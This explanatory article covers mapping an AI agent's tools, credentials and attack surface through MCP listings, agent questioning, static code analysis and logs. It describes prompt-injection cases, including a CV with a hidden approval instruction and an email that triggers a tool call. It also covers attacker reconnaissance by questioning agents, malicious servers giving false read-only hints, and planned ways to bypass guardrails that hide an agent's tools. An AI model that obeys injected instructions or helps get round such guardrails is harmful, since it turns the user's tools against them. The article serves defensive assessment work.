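# Runtime mapping of an AI system's capabilities and attack surface

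## What a capability map records

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop inside ordinary software. The software lets the model call tools, which are functions for jobs such as reading a mailbox or querying a database, and returns each result so that the model can choose the next step. Without tools, a model can only produce text, so it could write an email but not send it. An agent's capabilities therefore depend heavily on which tools and other programs somebody has connected to it, and on which passwords and tokens those tools use.

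A runtime capability map records what one running agent has access to and can do at a stated time. It starts with an inventory of the agent's tools, skills, connections and credentials, then adds the permissions behind each entry and the actions the agent can take by combining entries. People responsible for the agent can use the map to work out what the agent could do by accident and what an outsider could make it do.

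### How a model acts through tools

A model never executes anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes the loop in which software runs tools for the model. The software sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable definition of its arguments. When the model picks a tool, it writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, then stops. The software runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop repeats until the model stops for a reason other than a tool request, such as a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal.

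The model receives the function's schema and, later, its result, but never its code. If a file-search function also copies every file it opens to another server, the schema and result may not show this, and questioning the model will not reveal it.

Developers run most tools themselves, but Anthropic's servers can run web search, web page retrieval and code execution, sometimes several times before the developer's software gets a reply. The reply lists these tool calls, which have usually run by then.

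Developers once had to write a separate connector for every pairing of an AI application with a service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives both sides a common format. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the AI application the host, which creates one client for each server it connects to. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the same machine or on another company's. Each client asks its server for a list of tools, and the host merges the lists into one registry for the model. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the formal specification, states that no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. This isolation is sensible for security but makes mapping harder, because only the host has the merged list, while the code that runs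 the tools is in the servers.

A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the software loads into the model's context when a task needs it. A skill can change how the agent uses its existing tools without adding any to the list. If the agent can run code, a script inside a skill is effectively a new tool.

Credentials determine what a tool call can reach. A credential is a password, key or token that a tool uses to prove to another service that it may act, and the model need never see it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that agents often hold tokens for mail, payments and cloud services, and that misuse is much more damaging when tokens have wider permissions than the job needs.

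The following office agent is invented. An employee of a small software company uses it to deal with bug reports that arrive by email.

| Tool | Stated purpose | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| `read_mail` | Read messages in the employee's mailbox | Access token for that mailbox |
| `search_files` | Search the project folder on the company's shared drive | Key to a service account (an account that belongs to a program, not a person) |
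| `fetch_page` | Fetch a public web page and return its text | None |
| `post_comment` | Post a comment on a ticket in the project tracker | The employee's access token for the tracker |
| `run_tests` | Run the test suite of the team's code repository | None of its own; runs under the account that runs the agent's software |

This inventory is thin. The middle column contains the developer's description of each tool, which nobody has checked yet, and the right-hand column lists a credential but not how much access it grants.

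### Ability and access

A capability map records what a particular copy of a model has access to at a given time, such as a tool that sends mail and a token that the mail server accepts. It does not record "capability" in the sense of ability, such as whether the model can write a working exploit or keep a plan straight over fifty steps. Benchmarks measure ability by giving the model problems to solve.

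The literature has no settled terms for the difference, so comparing frameworks requires checking how each one defines its terms. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a governance framework for agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has, and calls the components and the design "affordances". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) nearly reverses this, treating capabilities as belonging to the AI system and affordances as the resources and opportunities in its surroundings. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) avoids the conflict by using "inherent" for what the AI has in itself and "extrinsic" for what it acquires through external tools.

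There is a practical reason to record actions as well as tools. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* points out that many different tools do much the same thing, so a governance rule written for one tool misses its equivalents. If the software company moves to a different project tracker, another function replaces `post_comment`, but the agent can still put text where colleagues, and perhaps customers, will read it.

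How do ability and access combine? *The Loss of Control Playbook* uses email as its example. An AI system with access to the infrastructure for sending mail can exercise its ability to communicate that way, and a system without the access cannot, however able it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds a further ingredient and writes the relation as a schema:

capability + autonomy + access → potential for consequential external action

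Here "capability" means ability, the plus signs mean combination, not addition, and the arrow marks a potential for action without implying that harm follows. So two copies of one model can carry quite different risks if one runs in an isolated test environment and the other talks to users and calls tools.

So a risk judgement needs both kinds of evidence, and it is easy to infer too much from either. A high score on a hacking benchmark doesn't show whether this installation holds a key to the payment system. If the company replaces the model behind the office agent with a stronger one, the table stays the same, but the new model may use the five tools, singly or in sequence, in ways the old one never managed. Even an empty inventory would not bring the risk to zero, since, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* observes, a model that only produces text still has influence through the people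 who rely on it.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) models an agent as a tuple A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which they execute and P the agent's authority and privileges. Benchmarks test M, while a capability map records T, P and the parts of E that affect what a call can do. The paper attributes security risk to the gap between P and the minimum that the task requires, especially where untrusted input can influence the tool calls. On this view, an agent can be dangerous even when every component works as its developer intended.

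### An attack surface made partly of text

Computer security has had a formal definition of "attack surface" since the 2000s. The attack surface consists of a system's entry points, exit points, channels and untrusted data items, except any that an attacker cannot use to do damage. An entry point is a method in the program through which data comes in from outside, and an exit point is one through which data goes out. Channels are the means by which others connect to the system. A stored item such as a file, a cookie or a database record is untrusted if an entry point reads from it or an exit point writes to it, because data can enter or leave indirectly through it, as when an attacker writes a file that the program reads later.

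Much of this applies easily to the office agent. Incoming mail, web pages and any document an outsider can get into the project folder are untrusted data. `read_mail`, `fetch_page` and `search_files` are entry points. `post_comment` is an exit point, and so is `fetch_page`, because a web address can carry data to whoever runs the site.

In a conventional program, hostile text usually needs a mistake in the code that handles it to do harm. That assumption does not carry over to an agent, because the text an agent reads can change what it does next. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions into material that the agent will read, and the model follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in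 the CV that tells the system to approve it for interview, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

The comparison in the post's title explains why engineers cannot simply patch this. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model cannot offer such a guarantee, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, without any inherent separation between instructions and data. Some measures, such as marking untrusted passages as data, make an attack harder, and David C does not call the problem unsolvable. But he advises designers to assume that an attacker could coerce the system into using its tools, and to assess the potential damage as if the attacker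 had direct access to them.

If that is right, the attack surface includes tools that no outsider can contact directly. A bug report sent by email can contain a sentence that leads the model to call `run_tests`, so that tool belongs on the surface, though the older definition might have treated it as internal. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) explains that data in an agentic system can flow from any untrusted interface to any output or later tool call, whereas conventional systems use programming languages, type systems and access controls to regulate where data goes. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety evaluation for agents, defines an attack surface as an interface through which an adversary can affect the agent's behaviour during execution, given some assumption about what the adversary can reach. That assumption matters because anybody can send the employee an email,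 but far fewer people can save a document to the project folder.

Agents also tend to have more places for such text to enter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what an agent adds to a bare model: tool interfaces, a memory store, channels to other agents, credentials, a file system, and state that lasts for minutes or hours. It says the attack surface grows with the product of these additions rather than their sum. This is better read as a warning than as a formula, but an example shows the likely reasoning. The office agent has three tools that bring in outside text and five that injected text could trigger, which makes 15 pairs. Adding one tool that both reads outside text and can be triggered by it makes four times six, or 24. Many of the pairs will be harmless, and permissions will block others, but someone has to check them.

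Deciding which entry points deserve attention first is harder. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) sorted 74 papers on attacks by the route the attack took. Tool and API responses appeared in 24 papers, retrieved documents in 17, and messages between agents in only 5. These figures reflect what researchers have chosen to study, so they are weak evidence of which routes attackers will use.

### Why the map has to come from the running system

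A design document lists the tools an agent is meant to have, but the actual set is often determined later, when the agent starts or while it works.

An agent's tool list can differ by user. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (specification page, 28 July 2026) lets a server vary the list based on a request's authorization, for example by returning only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. Two employees who start the same office agent may therefore get different tools. `post_comment` may never appear for an employee whose tracker account is read-only.

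It can differ by session too, though the cause is easy to misplace. The same page forbids a server to vary its list from one connection to another, or as a side effect of other requests on a connection. What changes between sessions is mostly on the host's side: which servers the user has switched on, and which credentials the host presents to them. (A server's list may also change over time, and a server built to an earlier version of the protocol may not follow the rule.)

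Depending on the task, a model may have tools midway through a session that it lacked at the start. A host with many servers can withhold most tool definitions until the model needs them, an approach called "progressive tool discovery" in Model Context Protocol. Skills are also loaded as needed.

According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), conventional risk management requires organisations to assess each new activity, and fully enumerate its scope, before deployment. This process does not work for agents with a broad remit. Assessors will not authorise behaviour they cannot characterise, and many agents never get past the experimental stage. Organisations usually respond by restricting the agent's actions until they fit the old procedure, which works for narrow, procedural tasks but rules out much else. A runtime map lets assessors observe an agent's scope instead of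 guessing it, but does not remove the difficulty, because it shows what the agent can do and not what it will do.

Someone still has to state in the design document what the task requires. A query can list the system's tools, but it can't supply that statement, and excess authority can't be measured without it.

A capability map should be complete, accurate and current. If the office agent's developer has also enabled a web search that runs on the model provider's servers, a map built only from the MCP servers will be incomplete because it omits that search. An entry can also be inaccurate. For example, `search_files` may be labeled "project folder" even though its service account can open the entire drive. A correct map can become outdated through drift, which is any later change that makes an entry false or leaves one missing, such as an administrator widening the permissions on the tracker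 token. Meeting one of these requirements does little to ensure the others, since a fresh query can return every tool in the system along with five inaccurate descriptions.

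## What the system lists about itself

The easiest way to start an inventory is capability introspection, which means querying the running system instead of relying on design documents. Where an agent gets its tools through MCP, most of this work requires only one kind of request, because any server that offers tools must list them when a client requests it. The replies take almost no effort to collect, but they contain only what each server's author chose to declare, and they omit several parts of the agent.

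### Asking a server for its tools

In the version of MCP dated 28 July 2026, a client can begin with a request named `server/discover`. Servers on that version must answer it, but clients may skip it, according to Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, the reference page for the official Python library. The reply lists the protocol versions the server supports, the kinds of feature it offers and, optionally, instructions for the model. In this reply, "capabilities" means those kinds of feature, which is another sense of the word. A server that declares the `tools` capability has a tool list, but the client must request that list separately.

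The server's instructions belong in the inventory because the host may place them in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery*, a page for the Ruby library, includes a sample reply in which the server instructs the model to use its tools as a last resort. Another server could instruct the model to use its tools first.

The server can also send its software's name and version. Model Context Protocol does not verify these self-reported details, so it restricts them to display, logging and debugging. An inventory needs a more reliable identifier, such as the web address of a remote server or the command that starts a local one.

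The request that returns the tools themselves is `tools/list`. Every entry has a name and an input schema. A title, a description, an output schema, icons, hints about behaviour and free-form metadata are all optional. Suppose that one server on the employee's machine provides all five tools of the office agent. A shortened reply could look like this, leaving out the message header and the fields that control caching:

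```json
{
  "tools": [
    {
      "name": "post_comment",
      "description": "Post a comment on a ticket in the project tracker",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "ticket_id": { "type": "string" },
          "text": { "type": "string" }
        },
        "required": ["ticket_id", "text"]
      },
      "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false, "destructiveHint": false }
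    },
    {
      "name": "search_files",
      "description": "Search the project folder on the shared drive",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["query"]
      },
      "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
    }
  ],
  "nextCursor": "page-2"
}
```

A server may split a long list into pages, and `nextCursor` in the last line means that another page exists. The client has to repeat the request with that value until a reply arrives without one. A mapping script that stops after the first reply records two tools, misses three and gets no error message.

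*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions from the protocol, leaves open whether successive pages come from one snapshot of the list. If the list changes between two pages, the combined result may describe a set of tools that never existed at any one moment.

The schema for `search_files` takes a query but no folder, so the model cannot pick a different folder through an argument. According to the tool's description, the search is limited to the project folder, but the reply doesn't show whether the server enforces this. The schema for `post_comment` accepts any string as a ticket number, so it doesn't confine the agent to the ticket it is working on.

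A tool's schema may not cover all the data the tool collects. A server can interrupt a call to ask the user for confirmation or a missing value, as Model Context Protocol (2026) describes in its announcement of the July revision. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

Under the previous version, a client opened with an `initialize` exchange. On a remote connection, the server then issued a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request. Model Context Protocol (2026) compares the old and new forms in a post on the release candidate. Calling a tool used to take two requests and now takes one, because each request carries the protocol version and the client's details. A program that maps an agent can therefore send `tools/list` as its first message.

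Removing sessions does more to make the map complete. Servers could previously change their lists in response to a call. In Alexander's example, a database server starts with the tool `connect_database` and adds `query` and `list_tables` only after the agent has used it. A map made at the start of such a session would have omitted the two tools that access the data.

Sessions also had no agreed length, so a server's author could not predict how long a list tied to a session would last. When Alexander wrote the proposal in March 2026, ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one open for as long as they ran.

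The revision forbids this pattern, so the database server now has to list `query` from the outset and make it require a connection identifier, which `connect_database` returns. This helps anyone mapping the system, because the list includes tools that the agent can't use yet. They still have to find the dependency between the tools, which is now in the tools' schemas and descriptions.

Lists may still vary by user. Alexander reconciles this with the new rules by pointing out that each request includes credentials, so the server can decide which tools to return without keeping a record of the connection. Whoever makes the map should therefore query with the agent's own credentials, not an administrator's.

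For the same reason, each list now comes with a label that controls whether a shared cache may serve it to other users. The Python library sets the label to "private" by default.

Many agents can also share one list. An agent that starts 20 subagents, each using the same five servers, might previously have needed 100 list requests, because any list could depend on the session. It now needs only five if the subagents present the same credentials.

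None of this applies to servers that still run an older version, so a mapping program has to handle both old and new versions. The Ruby library's client tries `server/discover` first and falls back to the old handshake, according to Model Context Protocol. Alexander reports an automated survey in which a language model classified the code of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers. In 90% of them the application never referred to the session identifier, and 2.5% stored application data under it. The change probably made little difference to the list for most servers, though the survey counted uses of the identifier and did not check whether lists changed mid-session.

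### Hints about what a tool does

The `annotations` field in the example holds hints, which are short claims by the server about a tool's behaviour. MCP has four true-or-false hints, each with a default for tools that omit it.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
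| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as web search does | True |

A client that follows the defaults assumes that a tool without hints may change things, destroy things and contact the outside world. In the example, `post_comment` carries `destructiveHint: false` because a comment adds to a ticket without erasing anything.

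Clients mostly use hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A host might run a read-only tool immediately but show a dialog before running a destructive one. However, the server supplies the hints for its own tools, so a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files. For this reason, the specification requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server.

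Some of the protocol's developers doubted that such hints were worth having. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post recounts that during the original review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every hint from an untrusted server. As a compromise, the specification lets each client decide how much weight to give a hint, based on the information it has about the server.

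If an unknown server marks a tool as destructive, believing it leads at most to an unnecessary confirmation, but if the server marks the tool as harmless, believing it removes a check. A claim that a tool is harmless therefore needs evidence from another source. The capability map should record where each hint came from and keep hints separate from verified information.

Even an accurate hint covers less than its name suggests. `readOnlyHint` covers changes, not confidentiality, so `search_files` could be correctly marked read-only and still return every salary file on the drive. `openWorldHint` depends on what counts as "external". Model Context Protocol notes that the word can mean outside the company's network or merely outside the local machine, and the office agent's project tracker could fall on either side. The post recommends treating whatever counts as external for a given tool as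 a possible source of untrusted content.

### What a tool list leaves out

A host can have built-in tools that no MCP server lists. Coding agents, for example, commonly include functions for editing files and running shell commands. These can matter more than all the listed tools, since an agent with an unrestricted shell can do most of what its user account can do. MCP servers also don't list tools that run on the model provider's servers.

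The tool list also omits skills. The office agent might have a skill for triaging bug reports, with instructions to search the shared drive for similar reports and paste the relevant passages into the ticket. The five entries in the tool list would stay the same, even though the agent would now routinely copy internal text into tickets that customers may read.

When a host loads tools on demand, the servers' lists contain more tools than the model has in its context. A server's list can also be shorter than the set of operations the model can run through it. For example, a server may offer one tool that searches a catalogue of operations and another that runs whichever operation the model picks. Its list then has two entries, while the catalogue could have hundreds.

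A listed tool can pass its input to another agent. Suppose the software company adds a tool named `ask_release_agent`, which takes a single string. In the list it looks no more powerful than `search_files`, but the agent that receives the string may be able to publish a new version of the company's product. That agent's tools and credentials belong to a different system, and the office agent's listing includes none of them.

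Model Context Protocol's tool definition has no field for the credentials a server uses to carry out a call. A developer could note them in the free-form metadata, but the protocol does not require it. So the reply for `search_files` doesn't identify the service account or show how much of the drive it can access. The host has the token it presents to the server, but the server may use different credentials to reach the drive or the tracker.

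MCP servers can also offer data and prompt templates. The protocol has separate requests for listing these, so an inventory based on `tools/list` alone misses them. Even with those requests, the list of data may be incomplete, because the protocol allows a tool to return a link to a resource, such as a file or a database record, that isn't in the server's resource list. The agent may learn that the resource exists only by calling the tool.

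### Agents that publish their own descriptions

A different protocol, Agent2Agent, can partly help with mapping an agent that sits behind another agent. Google introduced it in April 2025 as an open standard for communication between agents. An agent that uses it publishes an Agent Card, a machine-readable file with its name, description, network address, authentication requirements and "skills". A skill here is a kind of task the agent offers to perform, listed with a description and sometimes sample requests, not a package of instructions.

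MCP gives a schema for every function, whereas Agent2Agent lets agents cooperate without revealing their internal tools, so an agent's card need not list them. The release agent's card might advertise a skill called "prepare a release". The software company would learn from it what to ask for, but not that the agent holds a key to the public download server.

The publisher can sign the card, which lets a reader check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. A signature is not evidence that the description is true, so the card has much the same weakness as a hint. An agent may also give a fuller card to callers who authenticate, so a map should record whose credentials were used to obtain the card.

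### Published servers, working servers and tools in context

Correct counts of MCP servers can differ by a factor of more than twenty because people use the same term for different populations. A registry's count covers published servers, only some of which start and answer a request. The tools in a model's context are another population, which depends on which servers the host has connected to and how it selects from their tool lists.

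In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) measured the gap between published and working servers. The official registry held 24,135 servers on 22 August 2026, up from 16,548 on 14 July. Afsar randomly sampled 400 of the 7,258 active servers that run on the user's machine and come from npm, a public repository of JavaScript packages. A test program launched each server once, without credentials or repairs, and requested a list of tools from those that responded.

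Of the 400 servers, 195 (48.8%) completed the opening handshake, 150 (37.5%) failed it, 53 (13.3%) needed credentials, and two had unavailable packages. The high failure rate is surprising, because researchers usually blame missing credentials when they cannot test a public server. Some of the 150 failures may have been due to missing keys or settings, since a program that lacks one may exit without explaining why. Each server was tried only once, so 48.8% is a lower bound on the share that could start.

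Earlier studies tended to pick popular servers or to repair broken ones until they ran. When Afsar tried the same test program on 24 hand-picked servers, 16 (66.7%) started. Afsar attributes the 17.9-point difference to selection. That is plausible, but the sample is small, and four fewer successes would have lowered the rate to 50%.

The 195 working servers listed 2,766 tools, with a median of 8 per server and a maximum of 300. Every tool had a valid schema and only seven lacked a description, but 58.8% had no hints. Server authors seem to make this choice for the whole server: 72 servers attached hints to all their tools, 122 attached them to none, and the remaining server had no tools. Model Context Protocol reports that clients vary in how strictly they apply the pessimistic defaults. This may be partly because a client that applied them strictly would ask for confirmation before using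 most of these tools.

Afsar's results don't carry over to the whole registry, because locally run npm servers made up 30.7% of it in August and servers available only over the network had grown to 49.7%. The results also don't show how quickly servers are adopting the July revision. Of the 195 servers, 192 settled on a protocol version from June 2025, but the test program opened with the older handshake, so some of them may also support the new version.

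A working server may still provide nothing to a given model, for example because the user has switched it off. A tool's name in the model's context can also differ from its name in the server's list. If two servers both offer a tool called `search_files`, Model Context Protocol recommends that the client distinguish them, perhaps by adding a prefix. An inventory needs both names so that anyone reading the logs can trace a call to the server that handled it.

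The map should include every tool that the host would run at the model's request, including those it would have to load first. Listing only the tools in context at one moment would miss any that the host loads on demand.

An organisation can get different counts of its own connections from different tools. *Going Deeper* (Trent, 2026), a blog post on Microsoft's security products, reports the case of a reader called Dean. His organisation's page for managing connectors to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, showed 122 MCP connections. The AI inventory in Microsoft's security dashboard and the applications page of Defender, the company's security software, each showed 5 MCP servers. A fourth product, meant to discover servers from network traffic, was still under development.

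According to Trent, both numbers can be correct. The 122 are connectors available or switched on for Copilot, many of which Microsoft publishes and enables by default, whether or not anybody uses them. The 5 are servers Defender has discovered and classified. Neither figure covers every server the organisation's agents can reach, and an assessment limited to the five would miss any that developers had added to settings files on their own computers. The account is second-hand and concerns one organisation, though Trent writes that the pattern is not unique to it.

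Trent thinks there is no point in waiting for the consoles' totals to match, because they cover different things. He recommends combining the sources and then removing duplicates, matching remote servers by address and local ones by the command and package that start them. Adding 122 and 5 could count a server twice if it appeared in both sources under different names.

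## Reconstructing the inventory from answers, code and traces

Sometimes an assessor has no reliable inventory. A customer checking a vendor's agent may have only a chat window, and a company may have lost track of who connected which server. The assessor then has to rebuild the inventory from the agent's answers, its source code, or records of what it did while running. Which of these is possible usually depends on the assessor's access, since few outsiders can read the code or install monitoring software.

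### Questioning the agent

An assessor can question an agent just by sending it messages and reading the replies. Many attackers can do the same, and Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* describes such questioning as part of reconnaissance.

Michael Samson automated the method in an open-source program, Agent Interrogator, and tested it in SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025). The program first asks the agent for its general capabilities, such as handling email. It then goes through them in turn, asking the agent which tools it uses for each one and what parameters those tools take. A second language model, GPT-4.1 in Samson's tests, interprets the replies, and the program adapts its next questions to them. The number of these cycles has a configurable limit, which Samson set to five.

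His target was the Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent, an open-source banking assistant with deliberate security flaws. He ran the program 20 times against each of three versions.

| Version | Tools | Result over 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Two banking functions | 19 runs found both, and one found neither |
| Extended | The banking functions plus Gmail tools from an MCP server | Every run found the same nine; three others appeared in 75%, 55% and 45% of runs |
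| Control | None | No run reported a tool |

Samson attributes the one failed baseline run to a transient error. The extended version is the more informative test because the agent's hard-coded prompts contained no documentation of the Gmail tools. The program still found them, and its best runs found all of them. The tool with the 45% detection rate was `gmail_reply_to_email`, which can send text to people outside the organisation. A single run would more likely than not have missed it.

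Samson attributes the falling rates to the cap, since five cycles are too few to work through a large set of tools. That is plausible, and raising the cap requires only more calls to the model.

The control result of zero inventions in 20 runs is reassuring, but at 95% confidence it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% per run. It is also weak evidence about agents that do have tools. With those agents, the program garbled a name in 3 of 20 runs, recording a malformed duplicate called `checkGetUserTransactions`. Without the code, an assessor could not tell this from a separate tool. According to PyPI's *Agent Interrogator*, the project page for the current release, the program now merges entries that share an identifier computed from the tool's name, parameters and return type. This removes repeats with different descriptions, but a garbled name would probably still produce a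 second entry.

### How far repetition helps

Suppose that one run finds a certain tool with probability *p*. The run misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one run finds the tool is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For `gmail_reply_to_email`, *p* = 0.45, so five runs give 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%.

| Found in one run | At least once in 3 runs | At least once in 5 runs |
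|---|---|---|
| 75% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| 55% | 90.9% | 98.2% |
| 45% | 83.4% | 95.0% |

An assessor wants to find all three tools. The chances of missing each one in all five runs add up to about 7%, so the chance of finding all three is at least 93%, even if a run that misses one tool tends to miss the others too.

These figures are uncertain. An observed rate of 45% is 9 runs out of 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 68% for the true rate. If the true rate is 23%, five runs would find the tool only 73% of the time, and it would take 12 runs to reach 95%.

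The formula also assumes that *p* is constant and that the runs are independent. If a mail server is online on half of all days, and a program finds its tools in 90% of runs on those days, the rate over many days is 45%, as in Samson's test. But if the assessor does all five runs on one day, the chance of finding the tools at least once is about 50%, because the server is either up or down for all five. Spreading the runs over several days and starting each in a fresh conversation makes the assumption of independence more reasonable.

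The cap of five cycles is another shared cause of misses. If a tool would come up only in the sixth cycle, every run misses it. Then *p* = 0, and the formula gives zero for any number of runs. Repetition cannot reveal the problem, because the results would look the same if the tool did not exist. The assessor has to change the cap, the questions, the user account or the method.

Loading tools on demand can push *p* towards zero. With Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude starts with only a search tool and any tools the developer has not deferred, and each search returns three to five matches. A question about email may bring up the mail tools, but a tool for a subject nobody asks about won't appear in the answers.

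Tools are harder to inventory in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark for conversational agents, because some are named only in knowledge-base documents. The agent must find the right document and unlock the tool before it can see the tool's parameters, and its instructions forbid it to guess names or unlock tools it does not plan to use. General questions about the agent's abilities could easily miss all of these tools.

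An agent may also have instructions to keep its tools secret. Agent Interrogator's list of wanted contributions includes ways to bypass such guardrails and to question any agents that the target can reach. SANS Institute notes that a tool leading to another agent currently appears as a single entry.

### Reading the code

An assessor with the source code can find tools that would never appear in the agent's answers. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can cover more than an agent's code. *Agents as Software* (2026) includes prompts, tool schemas, policies and memory settings among the things to check.

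Ordinary static analysis follows calls from one function to another, so it may miss the connection between an agent and its tools. A developer typically registers a tool by adding a marker above a function or putting the function's name in a list. The program need not contain a line that calls the function, because the model selects it at runtime.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTFLOW*, address this by teaching an analyser what such constructs mean in five popular frameworks for building agents. Their program, AgentFlow, recognises 143 constructs and traces each name back to its definition. From these facts it builds an agent dependency graph. The nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools, MCP servers and skills), memory stores and control policies such as approval steps. Three sets of edges connect them:

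- Component edges link an agent to the parts that its developer gave it.
- Control-flow edges run from an agent to each tool it may call and each agent it may hand work to, passing through an approval step if there is one.
- Data-flow edges show where information can travel, for instance from a prompt to an agent, from an agent into a tool's arguments, or between two agents through shared memory.

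Suppose the company builds the office agent in one of these frameworks and lets it hand work to the release agent, whose `publish` tool requires approval. The graph contains a control-flow path from the office agent to the release agent, through the approval step, to `publish`. The analysis can't predict whether the model will take that path, so it records every path the program permits.

A bill of materials comes from a query over the component edges. In conventional software, this is a list of the packages that a product contains. AgentFlow's version is a set of pairs:

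BOM(P) = {(*a*, *x*) : component edges connect agent *a* to component *x*}

Component edges pair the office agent with its prompt, its model, its five tools and the release agent. Because these edges have no direction, the definition, read literally, also pairs the release agent with `read_mail`, which the release agent cannot call. Control-flow edges have a direction, so they show which components can call which others.

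The prompt-to-tool query looks for sensitive tools that text in a prompt might influence. It returns triples of a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive tool *c* that meet three conditions:

1. Data can flow from *p* to *a*, perhaps through other agents.
2. Control can pass from *a* to *c*.
3. *a* can supply arguments to *c*.

The office agent's prompt, the release agent and `publish` form such a triple. As Wang and colleagues define the query, the approval step does not exclude this triple, so a reader of the results has to check for guards separately. The query also starts only from prompts, but a malicious email arrives as the result of a tool call. An assessor worried about prompt injection would need a version that starts from tool results, and the graph already has the edges for that.

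#### How well AgentFlow performed

Wang and colleagues collected 5,399 Python projects from GitHub. In a sample of 60, AgentFlow finished analysing 59 of them and recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges per project. Two existing analysers, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar, recovered medians of 4 and 2.5 nodes. Without a known total for comparison, these counts show that AgentFlow extracts more than the other two, but not how much it misses.

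AgentFlow completed bills of materials for 98 of 100 projects, listing 2,295 components and 1,008 relationships between them. Cisco's tool found 141 components and 22 relationships. Trusera's tool listed 3,615 entries, but these were mostly models and software packages and included no agents or tools.

AgentFlow found 565 capabilities but only 403 links between an agent and a capability, so at least 162 capabilities had no link to any agent. Some may be leftover code that no agent uses, and others may be working tools whose connection the analysis missed. An assessor would have to check each one to find out.

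The prompt-to-tool query flagged 238 projects, or 4.4% of the full collection. The flagged tools could send data outside in 129 projects, access files in 74, query a database in 42 and execute commands or code in 41, with some overlap. Two of the researchers checked 100 reports by hand and confirmed 73. Of the other 27, 25 had a valid path to a tool, but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had classified it. Thirteen of these 25 involved local file reads or path manipulation without writing or deletion. The researchers count these 13 as false alarms, but a map that covers confidentiality should keep them.

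They also examined 100 agents that had privileged tools but no report, and found 9 missed risks. The share of risks AgentFlow catches depends on how many agents it flags and how many it passes over, so this result doesn't imply a 91% detection rate. For example, if it flagged 100 agents and passed over 1,000, these rates would give 73 risks found and 90 missed, a detection rate of 45%.

#### What the code does not settle

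AgentFlow handles only Python programs built with the five frameworks it supports, and it is less effective where developers have written their own structures. It does not cover finished products such as Claude Code. Wang and colleagues also say that it does not replace analysis of the code inside a tool.

Even perfect analysis of the agent's code would leave gaps. A line of code that connects an MCP server contains the server's address but not its tools, which the assessor must get from the server through `tools/list`. The code can also list tools that a particular run lacks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents' source code, reports that Hermes registers 69 built-in tools but restricts which ones the model gets on each platform, and that Pi has seven but offers four by default.

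Credentials are harder still, because a program usually loads them from its environment when it starts, which leaves a serious gap in any bill of materials built from code alone. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta, 2026) proposes a format that adds fields for credential scope, tool permissions, memory and approval gates to existing software inventories. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) would also include system prompts, initial memory contents and the model's weights. It acknowledges that operators of closed models can't compute a fingerprint of the weights themselves and must rely on the provider's statement. Both proposals describe what a complete record should contain, but whoever compiles the record must still find the values.

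### Watching the agent run

The third source of evidence is a record of what the agent did. Most agent software can log prompts, replies and tool calls, and such a log shows that a tool existed and that the agent tried to use it. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the OpenClaw agent, shows that an investigator can use files on disk to reconstruct a timeline of tool calls, file operations, network requests and scheduled tasks, and to identify the subagents that the main agent started. A subagent's transcript often survives after the software deletes the subagent's entry from the session list.

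A log of tool calls includes only the tools that the agent used, but a log of the full requests to the model can also include unused ones, since the software sends tool definitions along with the conversation. With Claude, this is true even of tools that load on demand, because Anthropic requires the developer's software to send every full definition with every request so that its servers can search them.

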